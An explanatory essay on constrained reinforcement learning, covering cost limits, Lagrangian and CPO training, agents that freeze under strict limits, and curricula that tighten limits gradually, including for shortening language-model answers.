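# Training an agent under constraints it cannot yet satisfy

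## What does it mean to hold a learner to a rule it cannot yet keep?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings respond, and it receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it did. Over many attempts it comes to favour the actions that earn more reward. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, walking robots and language models this way. Most real tasks also come with rules. For example, a robot arm must not hit the people working beside it, and a data centre must stay below a certain temperature. Training agents under such rules is called constrained, or safe, reinforcement learning. The start of training is awkward because a new agent behaves more or less at random. It knows no more about keeping the rules than about doing the task, and by default it can learn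 either only by trial and error.

### Reward, cost and the limit

At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. Its policy, π, is the rule it uses to choose, usually a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible action. An episode is one run of the task from start to finish, and its return is the sum of its rewards. Most algorithms give later rewards slightly less weight, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γ to the power t, where the discount factor γ is just below 1. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected return, R(π), which is the average return over the randomness in the environment and in the agent's choices.

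A rule adds a second number. Each step now also carries a cost, for instance 1 for every moment in a forbidden area and 0 elsewhere. Costs add up over an episode just as rewards do, and C(π) is their expected total. The trainer sets a cost limit, d. The resulting problem is the constrained Markov decision process, which Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, take over from a 1999 book by Eitan Altman:

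maximise R(π) over all policies π, subject to C(π) ≤ d

A policy that satisfies the inequality is feasible. A task can have several costs, each with its own limit.

One way to enforce a rule is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the agent breaks it. Achiam and colleagues tried this on a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a region narrower than the circle. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned its reward but violated the constraint heavily. With a weight of 5, it kept violations low but never learned to earn any reward. There may be a good weight between the two, but nobody knows it in advance, and it changes from task to task. If the trainer sets a limit on violations instead, there is no need to guess the weight.

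### Average, episode, step

C(π) is an average, so a policy can satisfy a limit on it while exceeding that limit in individual episodes. Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2024), in *Relaxed Exploration Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of rescue workers who can survive three minutes in freezing water. If three minutes were the limit on average time in the water, a policy could comply by keeping workers in for one minute on half the calls and five minutes on the other half, and the workers would die on the five-minute calls.

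*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to formulate a constraint. Three of them matter most to the question of what a beginner can be expected to keep.

| What the limit applies to | Condition | Hard? |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost | The expected total cost of an episode is at most d | No |
| Every episode | The total cost of an episode is at most d, with probability 1 | Yes |
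| Every step | The cost of each single step is at most the limit for that step, with probability 1 | Yes |

A hard constraint must hold in every episode or at every step, and no amount of reward elsewhere can make up for a violation. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses the step-wise kind as h(x) ≤ 0 at every time step, where x is the state and h is positive only in unsafe states. One intermediate form, the chance constraint, caps the probability that an episode ever enters an unsafe state. It is stricter about rare disasters than a constraint on an average, but it still allows some of them, so it is not a hard constraint.

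Wachi and colleagues show that the two hard kinds of constraint are closely related. A limit on the whole episode becomes a limit on each step if the agent tracks how much of the limit remains, because the next step may use no more than that. For example, a worker who is allowed three minutes in the water and has spent two faces a one-minute limit from then on. Hard constraints tend to lower reward, though, because they rule out policies that a limit on the average would allow.

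A worked example by Bagci, Yalcindag and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, gives a feel for the size of that loss. A planner faces two equally likely situations, A and B, and tolerates a violation in 5% of decisions. A risky plan earns 1.0 and breaks a limit 60% of the time. A cautious plan earns 0.8, never violates in A and violates in 10% of cases in B. Standing down earns 0.3 and violates nothing. If the 5% is an average, the cautious plan wins in both situations: it earns 0.80 and violates at exactly 5%, with every violation falling in B. If the 5% must hold in each situation separately, only standing down remains in B, and the mean reward drops to 0.55. (Even this version is not hard in the sense above, since it still allows one violation in twenty.)

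The same pattern appeared when Bagci and colleagues trained real learners on five simulated air-strike scenarios. One policy violated the constraint in 3.4% of its test missions overall, well within the limit, but all the violations occurred in one scenario, where the rate was 17%. Another policy's violations were also confined to one scenario, with a rate of 3.9% overall and 19.5% in that scenario. The overall rate therefore understates the risk in the worst scenario.

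When the limit has to hold is a separate question. *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) distinguishes safe exploration, where the agent must comply throughout training, from safe convergence, where only the final policy must. People often confuse the two, although they require quite different methods. An agent can crash a million times in a simulator, but a car learning on a public road must not crash even once. It can still drive too slowly while it learns, as *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017) points out. So even within a single task, some breaches are only poor performance, while others are unacceptable from the first attempt.

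### Why the mistake comes first

Most algorithms in this field are model-free. They adjust the policy according to how past actions turned out, without a model to predict an action's consequences before the agent takes it. Saunders and colleagues conclude that, with no prior knowledge, such an agent learns to avoid a catastrophic action only after trying it, or a similar one, and suffering the consequences. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) makes the same point about states, noting that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label it undesirable.

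*Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) counts the mistakes an agent makes while learning which actions are unsafe, using a simple case. The agent faces a row of slot machines. Safe machines never do damage, and an unsafe machine does damage with some probability μ on each pull. The agent tries machines at random and drops any machine the first time it does damage, so it never drops a safe one. It pulls each unsafe machine 1/μ times on average before dropping it, so a machine that does damage once in a hundred pulls gets about a hundred pulls. As long as the agent keeps sampling every remaining machine, it finds all the unsafe ones in finite expected time.

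The agent's total exposure to unsafe machines has a fixed bound, whereas in the usual version of the problem, which asks for the best machine, losses grow without limit. But the agent must have exactly one accident with each unsafe machine, because the accident is the only evidence it gets.

A rule that tolerates a small failure rate is harder to apply, because one accident doesn't show that the rule has been broken. Bagci and colleagues calculate that it takes at least 59 trials without a violation to show with 95% confidence that a plan violates in at most 5% of its executions. If the true rate were 5%, the chance of 59 clean trials would be 0.95 to the power 59, or just under 5%. An agent that backs away after every early accident may never collect 59 clean trials.

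### Two ways of training under a limit

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a price. The algorithm maximises R(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ is the weight on the penalty, and after each batch of episodes it adjusts the weight:

new λ = max(0, λ + α(C(π) − d))

Here α sets how fast λ changes. λ rises while cost exceeds the limit and falls once cost drops below it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price of violation. The most common version, PPO-Lagrangian, combines λ with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small.

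λ reacts to violations only after they happen. It usually starts at zero, so the agent initially incurs no penalty for breaking the rule. It then accumulates past errors, which makes it prone to overshoot, and the constrained quantity can oscillate around its limit. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* compares the update to the integral term of an industrial controller and reports a remedy also used in such controllers, which is to add terms that respond to the current error and its rate of change.

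Achiam and colleagues tried starting with a high penalty, setting the initial λ to 1,000 in their simplest environments. The agent complied, but this could substantially reduce its return. A high initial λ also doesn't guarantee compliance later in training. In the circle task, the four-legged robot roughly kept its limit until about the 350th round of training, when it learned to run. Running made violations earn far more reward, so the λ needed to deter them jumped. The algorithm could not raise λ fast enough, and violations spiked. An agent can therefore comply early in training simply because it is not yet skilled enough to break the rule.

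Achiam and colleagues proposed constrained policy optimization (CPO) as an alternative that applies the limit to each update. From episodes under the current policy, CPO estimates how a small change would affect both return and cost. It then considers only policies close to the current one, within a trust region, and picks the one with the highest predicted return among those with a predicted cost of at most d. It recomputes the multiplier λ at each update instead of carrying over an old value.

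This comes with a guarantee, of a kind. After an update, the expected cost satisfies

C(new π) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the size of the trust region and ε measures how far the new policy's choices could shift expected future cost in the worst single state. The second term on the right is the permitted overshoot. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, both ordinary values, the factor in front of ε is about 1,400, so on paper the bound is very loose. In practice CPO did much better than that: its cost settled close to the limit in all the experiments, and in the simplest ones almost exactly on it.

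The more serious gap for a beginner is that the theory behind CPO assumes the first policy is already feasible, and a randomly initialised network may be far from feasible. Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2026) stress in *Feasible Constraint Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that the update has a solution only if the trust region and the set of feasible policies overlap. When they do not, CPO falls back on a recovery step that lowers cost and ignores reward. These steps are not guaranteed to make progress, as the air-strike study illustrates with a related learner, ASCPO. In all three runs, ASCPO began each of its 40 updates above the limit. In 29, 20 and 33 of those updates, respectively, the whole trust region was infeasible, so the update could only reduce cost. The policy stayed almost uniformly random to the end. Bagci and colleagues have not isolated the cause and warn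 that their one-decision version of the method may be to blame.

Wachi and colleagues credit neither CPO nor PPO-Lagrangian with a theoretical safety guarantee, a harsher verdict than CPO's inventors give. Training records support this verdict for early training. Bagci and colleagues ran four learners of this average-cost type, including CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, three times each for 8,000 simulated missions. The 5% limit on violations would have allowed 400 per run, but the actual counts ranged from 533 to 1,416. Over the last thousand missions, only six of the twelve runs were within the limit.

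### When the reward never arrives

An agent held to the final limit from the first episode will break it for a while, and sometimes the agent then fails to learn. That failure can happen even in a simulator, where a trainer might accept the violations.

Tzannetos, Kamalaruban and Singla (2025), in *Curriculum Design for Trajectory-Constrained Agent*, study a hard limit on each episode's total cost. They build the limit into the reward, so an episode earns its return if it stays within the limit and nothing otherwise. Their simplest task is a binary tree. The agent starts at the root and goes left or right at each node until it reaches a leaf after H choices. Every leaf is a goal, but the cost of reaching it rises from left to right, and only the leftmost leaf is within the limit.

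An untrained agent chooses left with probability one half at each node. It must choose left H times in a row to be rewarded, which happens with probability (1/2)^H, so it needs 2^H attempts on average to get its first reward. That is 4,096 attempts for H = 12 and more than a million for H = 20. Until then every episode returns zero, even one in which the agent turned left eleven times out of twelve, so an algorithm that learns from differences in reward has none to learn from.

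The difficulty comes from the hard limit, since the task is trivial. Under a limit on average cost, the agent would collect reward at every leaf, and the differences in cost would steer it left. Under the hard limit it loses that information, because a near miss and a gross violation both count as failure. So the strictest rule can be the least informative to learn from, even though it is the one a trainer has most reason to insist on once the agent is in use.

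Language models run into a version of the same problem. Tzannetos and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, on arithmetic word problems, rewarding it only for correct answers within a strict length limit. Before this training, the model wrote around 140 tokens (word fragments) per answer and got 77% of the problems right when tested on a laptop, but none within the limit. With the full limit applied from the start, rewards came late or not at all, and answer length changed only late in training. The model eventually produced answers of about five tokens, 61% of them correct. A pretrained model does not start from random behaviour, which presumably helps, and the tree's exponential count does not necessarily apply to every task.

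### When the agent stays at the start

An agent can also receive plenty of information and draw the wrong lesson from it. Shperberg and colleagues built a small grid world, RiverGrid, around the rescue-worker example. The agent must reach a goal tile on the far side of a river, and each time step on a river tile counts as 1 toward a limit. In one layout, the limit is five and the crossing takes at least five river tiles. The agent can stay within the limit by walking straight ahead, but it has no slack, because a pause or a wrong turn in the water also counts toward the limit.

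Shperberg and colleagues gave this task to both CPO and PPO-Lagrangian. Both ended with an agent that stays where it started.

Standing still incurs no cost, so it satisfies the limit whether that applies to the average, to every episode or to every step. It also makes sense that an agent would get stuck standing still. An unskilled agent that enters the river tends to stay too long and seldom reaches the goal, so its early attempts bring cost and hardly any reward. Both algorithms respond by lowering cost, and the easiest way to do that is to stay on the bank. The agent then never practises the crossing, so it never corrects its low estimate of the value of entering the river. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because Shperberg and colleagues do not trace the mechanism in their runs.

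The air-strike study measured this, at least for one learner. In two of the five scenarios, the constrained learners recommended plans that did not commit the aircraft in 23 of 30 cases. Yet good plans existed, since unconstrained PPO found one that was both effective and free of violations in three of its six attempts at these scenarios. To get there, it went through a phase in which about two thirds of its training missions violated a limit.

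The learner that Bagci and colleagues designed themselves could not pass through such a phase. It could try untested plans in a scenario only while its violation rate there stayed near 5%, so each violation stopped exploration there for about 20 missions. In two runs of one scenario, it committed the aircraft in only 58 and 64 of 1,200 missions, of which 55 and 54 ended in a violation, and it settled on standing down. In a third run with the same limit, it happened to draw better plans early on, committed 301 times with 46 violations, and found the good plan. Luck in the first few tries determined whether the agent learned the task or settled on standing down. The study offers the same explanation for the other constrained learners only as a hypothesis.

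Freezing looks like success if only violations are counted. The violation record also doesn't show whether the agent failed to find a compliant plan or no such plan exists. *Safeguarded Progress in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes another case of freezing, in which an agent estimates the risk of each action and refuses any above a cap. If the cap is very low, the agent never tries some actions that may be optimal, because it initially believes they are too dangerous. Any test of a constrained agent should therefore report how often the agent did the task as well as how often it broke the rule.

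Even a well-designed algorithm can need much more training to meet a limit fully than to come close to meeting it. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) compares these two goals for tasks with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. If the final policy may exceed its average limit by a small ε, the number of learning episodes grows as SAH³/ε², no worse than for a task without any constraint. If the final policy must not exceed the limit at all, the number grows as SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²), where ζ describes how much room the limit leaves, so halving that room quadruples the number of episodes. These results concern only the final policy, so they don't justify violations during training.

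### What the trainer can change

If enforcing the full rule from the first episode either gives the agent no useful signal or teaches it not to act, the trainer has to make early training easier. One way is to loosen the limit at first. In the example of Shperberg and colleagues, the rescue workers practise in warmer water with a tolerance of fifteen minutes, which shrinks towards three as they improve. The trainer can also keep the limit fixed and start with tasks where a beginner has a fair chance of complying.

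Neither of these helps when a violation is intolerable even in training. The missing knowledge then has to come from something other than the agent's own experience. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early statement of the safe-exploration problem, notes that real projects often hard-code the avoidance of catastrophic behaviour. Such hard-coding is the simplest kind of guard, meaning anything outside the policy that forbids or replaces its actions. The paper also suggests demonstrations, which could give the agent a reasonable baseline policy and keep its later exploration close to it. Saunders and colleagues are wary of relying on demonstrations alone, since any difference between the human's behaviour and the agent's imitation of it can produce an unsafe action, and later reinforcement learning can reintroduce catastrophic behaviour.

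The choice depends first on who or what gets hurt when the beginner fails. With an accurate simulator, a trainer can loosen the rule, but then has to worry about whether the agent will give up the habits it formed while the rule was loose. Shperberg and colleagues include a second RiverGrid layout, with a limit of one river tile, because relaxing the rule might do harm there. A trainer who works with real cars or real patients has to bring in the knowledge from outside, and will want to know how much of it the agent has absorbed by the time the help ends.

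## Can the limit start loose and tighten as the agent improves?

The limit can start loose and tighten as the agent improves, and engineers did this by hand before the method had a name. A relaxation is a period of training in which the limit is looser than the one that applies in use. A tightening schedule is the rule that moves the loose limit towards the final one. The trainer decides how loose to start, how fast to tighten, and whether to tighten according to training time or the agent's progress. This makes sense only if early violations are harmless, so the experiments below trained agents in simulators or on mathematics problems.

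### Robots that learn to walk first and walk gently later

In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (2019), Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues trained a controller in simulation for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. They rewarded the robot for following commands and penalised things like high joint torque and speed. The robot moved unnaturally if the penalties were low, but if they were high it stood still, because standing is already a fairly good solution when every motion is penalised. Constrained learners froze in the same way at the edge of the river.

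Their remedy was to multiply all the penalties, except those that measure the task itself, by a factor k that starts at 0.3 and creeps up to 1. After each round of training,

new k = k^0.997

Raising a number between 0 and 1 to a power slightly below 1 moves it slightly closer to 1, so k reaches 0.41 after 100 rounds, 0.76 after 500 and 0.9 after about 810. Hwangbo and colleagues suspect that many other rules with this general shape would work as well. The starting value has to be low enough to stop the robot from settling into a standing posture, and they report that the first hundred rounds are enough to tell whether it is.

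The real ANYmal then ran at 1.5 metres per second, beating the previous record of 1.2. We can't tell from this record how much the growing penalties contributed, because the alternatives that Hwangbo and colleagues tested differed in how they modelled the motors. Even at full strength, a penalty can also be outweighed by enough reward. Later locomotion work moved towards explicit limits because they need less tuning. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints* (2023), Kim, Oh and colleagues found that with limits they had to tune only a single reward coefficient.

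Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for "Constraints as Terminations"), combined explicit limits with gradual tightening. Whenever the robot violates a constraint, the algorithm treats the episode as having ended with some probability δ, which means that it multiplies all reward from that moment on by 1 − δ. The simulated robot keeps moving, so it can still learn how to recover. For each constraint,

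δ = p · min(1, c / c_max)

where c is the size of the violation, c_max is a running average of the worst violations in recent batches, and p is the highest probability the trainer allows. If the robot violates several constraints at once, the largest δ counts.

The trainer tightens a constraint by raising p. For soft constraints, p grew from 0.05 to 0.25 over training. Suppose the robot violates a constraint at the worst recent level for ten steps in a row, which is a fifth of a second at its 50 decisions per second. At p = 0.05 it keeps 60% of its later reward (0.95 to the power 10), and at p = 0.25 it keeps less than 6%. The constraint also tightens through c_max. As the robot improves, its worst violations shrink, so a violation of any given size removes more of its later reward than before.

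Chane-Sane and colleagues kept some constraints strict from the start, holding p at 1 throughout for collisions of the knees or body and for the force with which the feet strike the ground. When they tried p = 1 for every constraint, the robot earned no reward. With more than 60 constraint terms, a robot that cannot yet walk probably violates at least one at every moment, which leaves it no reward to learn from.

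With the split between hard and soft constraints, the robot scored 683 on flat ground in simulation and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time. A more complicated constrained method scored 593 and exceeded the limit 8% of the time. Policies from four training runs then controlled a real robot, Solo-12, on stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They succeeded in 79% of attempts and again exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time. A variant that also expressed the walking task as a constraint succeeded in 91% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time.

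These results are good evidence that soft constraints work better than hard ones at the start of training. They are weaker evidence for tightening the constraints later, because Chane-Sane and colleagues did not compare their schedule with a run that kept p at 0.25 throughout. *SoloParkour* (2024) uses the same split for a robot that navigates by camera, also so that the robot can learn agile movement before enforcement becomes stricter.

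A trainer can also introduce the constraints one kind at a time. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) starts with the requirement to reach the right final state, then gradually adds limits on the states along the way.

### One task with two limits

Shperberg and colleagues formalized this kind of practice as relaxed exploration constrained reinforcement learning. The problem has two constrained Markov decision processes that differ only in their cost limits. The deployment limit, d_deploy, is equal to or lower than the training limit, d_train. The agent can train for up to B episodes under d_train. Only its final policy counts, and that policy must satisfy d_deploy while earning as much reward as possible. In a simulator, d_train can be infinite.

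One could spend all B episodes at the loose limit and then switch. Shperberg and colleagues instead lower the limit a little after each episode and let an existing algorithm, such as CPO or PPO-Lagrangian, do the learning. They tried three fixed schedules. If p is now the fraction of training completed, the linear one is

d = (1 − p) · d_train + p · d_deploy

The cosine schedule replaces the weight 1 − p with cos(πp/2), which falls slowly at first. The exponential schedule uses a rescaled version of e^(−p), which falls fastest at the beginning.

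Suppose the rescue workers from the previous section are allowed fifteen minutes in the water at the start of training and three at the end, and training lasts 1,000 episodes. The linear schedule then lowers the limit by 0.012 minutes, or about 0.7 seconds, per episode.

| Training completed | Linear | Cosine | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15.0 min | 15.0 min | 15.0 min |
| 25% | 12.0 min | 14.1 min | 10.8 min |
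| 50% | 9.0 min | 11.5 min | 7.5 min |
| 75% | 6.0 min | 7.6 min | 5.0 min |
| 100% | 3.0 min | 3.0 min | 3.0 min |

A fixed schedule lets the trainer calculate in advance how much time the workers may spend in the water. The linear limit averages nine minutes, so it permits about 9,000 minutes over the whole of training, compared with 3,000 if the final limit applied throughout. The cosine schedule permits about 10,600 minutes and the exponential one about 8,000. The trainer can also set the total first and work out the starting limit from it. For a total of 6,000 minutes, a linear schedule would start at nine minutes instead of fifteen.

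These are permitted totals, and a learner can exceed them. For CPO, Shperberg and colleagues prove an upper bound on the total, which for a linear schedule is

B · (d_train + d_deploy) / 2 + the sum of the permitted overshoots, one per update

The overshoot term comes from CPO's guarantee, and its theoretical value is enormous at ordinary settings. When people are in real water, nobody should rely on this bound before measuring how far the learner actually overshoots.

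At least one related curriculum predates the one by Shperberg and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first based on cost limits. *ROI-Constrained Bidding via Curriculum-Guided Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2022) trains agents that buy advertising and must achieve a minimum return on investment. One of its curricula lowers that minimum by 20% at the start of a bidding period and restores it along a cubic curve, so that halfway through the period the minimum is only 2.5% below its full value.

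### What a looser start gained

The main tests used Safety Gym, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. A wheeled robot had to push a box into a target area, drive to a goal or press the right button, in surroundings crowded with hazards. Each step in which it entered a dangerous area, touched a dangerous object or pressed a wrong button added 1 to its cost. Training ran for 10 million steps, with a relaxed limit for the first 9.5 million and the final limit for the rest. Shperberg and colleagues ran every combination of task, algorithm and schedule five times, using different random numbers each time.

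Every schedule raised the return on every task compared with the same algorithm trained under the final limit throughout. The table gives the smallest and largest improvement across the three tasks. The "dynamic" schedule, explained below, responds to the agent's progress.

| Schedule | Gain over PPO-Lagrangian | Gain over CPO |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10% to 300% | 3% to 30% |
| Cosine | 20% to 400% | 10% to 40% |
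| Linear | 20% to 600% | 5% to 60% |
| Dynamic | 40% to 900% | 15% to 80% |

Only the PPO-Lagrangian column shows a gain that a trainer could use. The original algorithm and its relaxed versions all met the final limit, so the extra return came from better behaviour within the rule. CPO broke the final limit even without relaxation, and its relaxed versions broke it by a similar amount, so their gains came from policies that the trainer could not deploy. A tightening schedule changes what the agent explores, but it cannot make an algorithm comply if it does not already do so on its own.

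A ninefold improvement is easier to achieve over a learner that earns almost no reward, so the range of percentages may reflect how badly the strict limit hurt PPO-Lagrangian on some tasks as much as how good the final policy was.

The extra cost during training was lowest for the exponential schedule, higher for the linear and highest for the cosine, the same order as the permitted totals above. Although the cosine schedule permitted the most violations, it had the highest return of the three fixed schedules on only one task. The linear schedule had the highest return on the other two.

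In *Efficient Exploration Using Extra Safety Budget in Constrained Policy Optimization*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2023) report better results with a variant of CPO. It gives the learner an extra allowance for unsafe moves early in training and gradually withdraws it. In the final stage, the variant met the cost limit and performed better than its competitors. But Xu and colleagues modified the optimisation itself, whereas Shperberg and colleagues changed only the limit given to it.

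### Tightening at the learner's pace

A fixed schedule keeps tightening the limit even if the agent has learned nothing. In RiverGrid, agents trained with each of the three fixed schedules learned to make the five-tile crossing, where agents trained with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian had frozen. But in the layout with a one-tile limit, all three schedules produced agents that broke the final rule.

The dynamic schedule of Shperberg and colleagues waits for the agent. A separate program, the teacher, compares the average reward and cost over the latest window of episodes with those over the window before. If either has changed by more than 10%, the agent is still learning and the limit stays where it is. If both are stable and the agent is within the current limit, the teacher sets a new one:

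new d = max(d_deploy, c − (c − d_deploy) / episodes left)

where c is the agent's average cost in the latest window. If the agent has settled above the current limit, the teacher adds random noise to its policy to shake it out of the habit.

The formula is less aggressive than it may look, because the teacher mostly locks in improvements that the learner has already made. Suppose a worker with a fifteen-minute limit has settled at ten minutes, with 500 episodes to go. The new limit is 10 − 7/500, or about 9.99 minutes. Almost all of that reduction is time the worker was not using. If the worker had used all fifteen minutes, the limit would fall by only about a second and a half. The teacher still gave the best return on all three Safety Gym tasks, with about the same extra cost during training as the linear schedule.

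Tzannetos and colleagues designed CurLTraC for hard limits on a whole episode. It chooses the limit closest to the target at which the current policy still earns a set average reward, β. They use β = 0.5 throughout, so in a task with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the agent succeeds about half the time under the chosen limit. If the agent cannot reach 0.5 even without a limit, the requirement drops to whatever it can reach.

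This takes hardly any extra computation, because the algorithm uses the lengths and results of earlier attempts and needs no additional ones. Suppose a language model has recently attempted a problem ten times and produced eight correct answers, with lengths of 60, 70, 80, 90, 100, 110, 130 and 150 tokens. The next limit is 100, the lowest that lets five of the ten attempts succeed. As the model produces shorter correct answers more often, the fifth-shortest gets shorter, and the limit falls with it until it reaches the target.

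The target is success about half the time because an agent has as little to learn from constant success as from constant failure. The exact value doesn't seem critical. In the binary tree, the method worked well across a wide range of β between 0.1 and 0.9, although higher values slowed the tightening.

### Why half the successes can be enough

A proof is also possible for the binary tree, where a beginner needs 2^H attempts on average to reach the one permitted leaf, on the far left. CurLTraC begins with a limit that admits the whole left half of the leaves. Success then depends only on the first turn, so the reward indicates whether that turn was correct. Once the agent has learned to go left at the first turn, the limit drops to admit only the leftmost quarter, and success depends on the second turn. After H such stages, the limit admits only the correct leaf.

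At stage t, the number of attempts required is

ln(2/δ) / (2ε² (1 − ε)^(t−1))

Here ε is the remaining chance of a wrong turn at each node, and δ (unrelated to CaT's δ) is the chance that the learner draws the wrong conclusion from its sample. The last factor accounts for the attempts an agent wastes when it still errs at earlier nodes. Tzannetos and colleagues set ε = 2/(H + 1) and add up the stages, which gives a total that grows as H³ instead of 2^H.

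For H = 20 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 12,400 attempts, compared with more than a million without the curriculum. For H = 12, the reduction is much smaller, from 4,096 attempts to about 2,750.

However, the guarantee applies to each turn separately. With ε = 2/21, the agent goes left at least 90.5% of the time at each node, but the guaranteed probability of twenty correct turns in a row is only about 14%. Guaranteeing 90% over the whole path requires a much smaller ε. The bound still grows cubically, but for H = 20 it rises to about 1.4 million attempts, which is no better than waiting for a lucky first success. At H = 30, the bound is about 4.7 million attempts, compared with a billion for waiting, so the curriculum is clearly better again.

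This comparison is rough, because the bound for the curriculum is a worst case and the figure for the strict limit optimistically assumes that one success teaches the agent the entire path. In the experiments, with H = 12, CurLTraC did better than training under the final limit. The proof is best read as an explanation of why a moving limit helps. The agent needs a series of successes, each about as likely as a coin flip, instead of one very unlikely success.

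It also depends on the tree's lower-cost leaves being next to each other. Each time the limit tightens, the agent has to make one more correct turn, and the earlier turns remain correct. A task has no such path if its lowest-cost solution looks nothing like its moderately low-cost ones. The one-tile river seems to be a small example.

Even when tightening works, performance usually dips along the way. In the language-model runs of Tzannetos and colleagues, the average reward fell as the limit tightened, hovered around 0.5, and then rose once the model had adapted. *WARL* (2026) reports a similar dip when the help is an artificial force instead of a loose limit. The force supports the bodies of simulated legged robots as they learn jumps and other movements, and the training program withdraws it according to the robot's success rate. Success falls when the robot must rely on its joints alone,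 then recovers. The robot learns the rough movement quickly, so most of the training time goes into withdrawing the force.

### Teaching language models to be brief

For a language model, the constraint can be a limit on the length of its answer, since every token takes time and computing power. Tzannetos and colleagues tested CurLTraC on two sets of arithmetic word problems, SVAMP and the harder GSM8K, with two models, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B and the larger MetaMath-Llemma-7B. The limit for each problem was a percentage of the length of the original model's answer, 10% for Qwen and 20% or 35% for MetaMath. The table gives the percentage of test problems that each model solved within the limit by the end of training.

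| Training method | SVAMP, Qwen | SVAMP, MetaMath | GSM8K, Qwen | GSM8K, MetaMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CurLTraC | 74 | 63 | 60 | 53 |
| Constant penalty on length | 69 | 54 | 50 | 47 |
| Fixed exponential schedule | 55 | 48 | 20 | 10 |
| Final limit from the start | 59 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No limit | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Training under the final limit failed completely in every setting except Qwen on SVAMP, where it reached about 60%. It is more surprising that the fixed exponential schedule failed, because CurLTraC's own limits fall roughly exponentially on average. But the right speed isn't known beforehand, and the model can shorten its answers faster on some problems than on others. When Tzannetos and colleagues replaced the separate limit for each problem with one adaptive limit for all of them, the model improved faster at first but levelled off at a lower score in all four settings.

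The constant penalty on length is the strongest competitor. It came within 5 to 10 points of CurLTraC everywhere, and on GSM8K with Qwen it led 52% to 43% halfway through training. But someone has to find a suitable penalty for each new task, and the penalty isn't tied to any particular limit.

On a laptop, Qwen trained with CurLTraC solved 74% of the SVAMP problems within the limit, compared with 61% after training at the final limit. Its average response time fell from 7.5 seconds to 0.6. Its accuracy was 17 percentage points lower than that of Qwen trained with the same kind of reward and no limit, which got 91% right using about 120 tokens. The gap was only 3 points when compared with the original model, which got 77% right at full length.

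The answers also became extremely short. A tenth of the original length would be about 14 tokens on average, but the trained model used about three. The reward gave no extra credit for going that far below the limit. Perhaps it was a side effect of having to meet the tightest limits among the individual problems. Examples from the training runs show the written working gradually disappear. Full sentences are replaced by a bare calculation, and in one of MetaMath's examples only the answer is left. Tzannetos and colleagues leave open what happens inside the model when it stops writing out the steps. A three-token response contains no working that a reader could use to check how the model reached its answer.

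Hammoud, Alhamoud and colleagues (2025), in *Train Long, Think Short*, use a fixed schedule with better results, probably in part because their limit is softer. At training step t the token budget is

B(t) = max(1, B₀ · γ^⌊t/T⌋)

so it is multiplied by γ every T steps. In the main experiment it starts at 256 tokens, drops by about 30% every 150 steps, and thus goes through roughly 179 and 125 to end at 87. The model, Qwen-2.5-7B, earns separate rewards for a correct answer, for the right format and for length. The length reward is highest when the answer exactly uses up the budget and falls to zero at twice the budget. A correct answer that is far too long still earns its reward for correctness, so the model never faces the silence that defeats a beginner under a hard limit.

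When trained and tested on GSM8K, the curriculum model solved 86.2% of the problems, compared with 82.7% for a model that had the 87-token budget from the start. Both used just under 90 tokens on average. The untrained model got 83.6% right but used 258 tokens. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the curriculum model also did better, solving 43.4% against 38.8%, but answers averaged 137 tokens, well over the budget. The model seems to exceed the budget when problems need longer answers. This may be sensible, but it means the budget is a target rather than a strict limit.

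How the limit fell from 256 to 87 tokens also mattered. Hammoud and colleagues compared one big cut halfway through training with three or seven smaller ones. Average accuracy over five test sets was 52.4% with the single cut and 57.9% with either three or seven, and most of the difference came from the hardest problems. On MATH500, the model with the single cut scored only 9.8%, against 37.4% and 38.4% for the other two. Replacing the exponential schedule with equal steps raised the average to 60.0%, with answers five tokens longer. The linear schedule also beat the exponential one in Safety Gym. Two settings are too few to establish a general rule, but in both, the exponential schedule does most of its tightening early, when the learner presumably benefits most from a loose limit.

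### A fixed budget with a moving price

The alternative is to leave the limit alone and adjust the penalty for exceeding it. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LACONIC*, apply the Lagrangian method to answer length. The trainer sets an average budget of B tokens. Each answer of length L receives its usual reward r, for instance 1 if it is correct, minus a penalty for excess length:

r − λ · max(0, (L − B)/B)

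After each batch, the algorithm adjusts λ as in the standard method, in proportion to the percentage by which the average length is over or under budget, but only up to a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 tokens and λ = 0.4, a correct answer of 3,000 tokens earns 0.8 instead of 1. If the model's answers stay within budget on average, λ falls to zero and training continues without a length penalty. The ceiling ensures that a correct answer of any length scores higher than a short wrong one.

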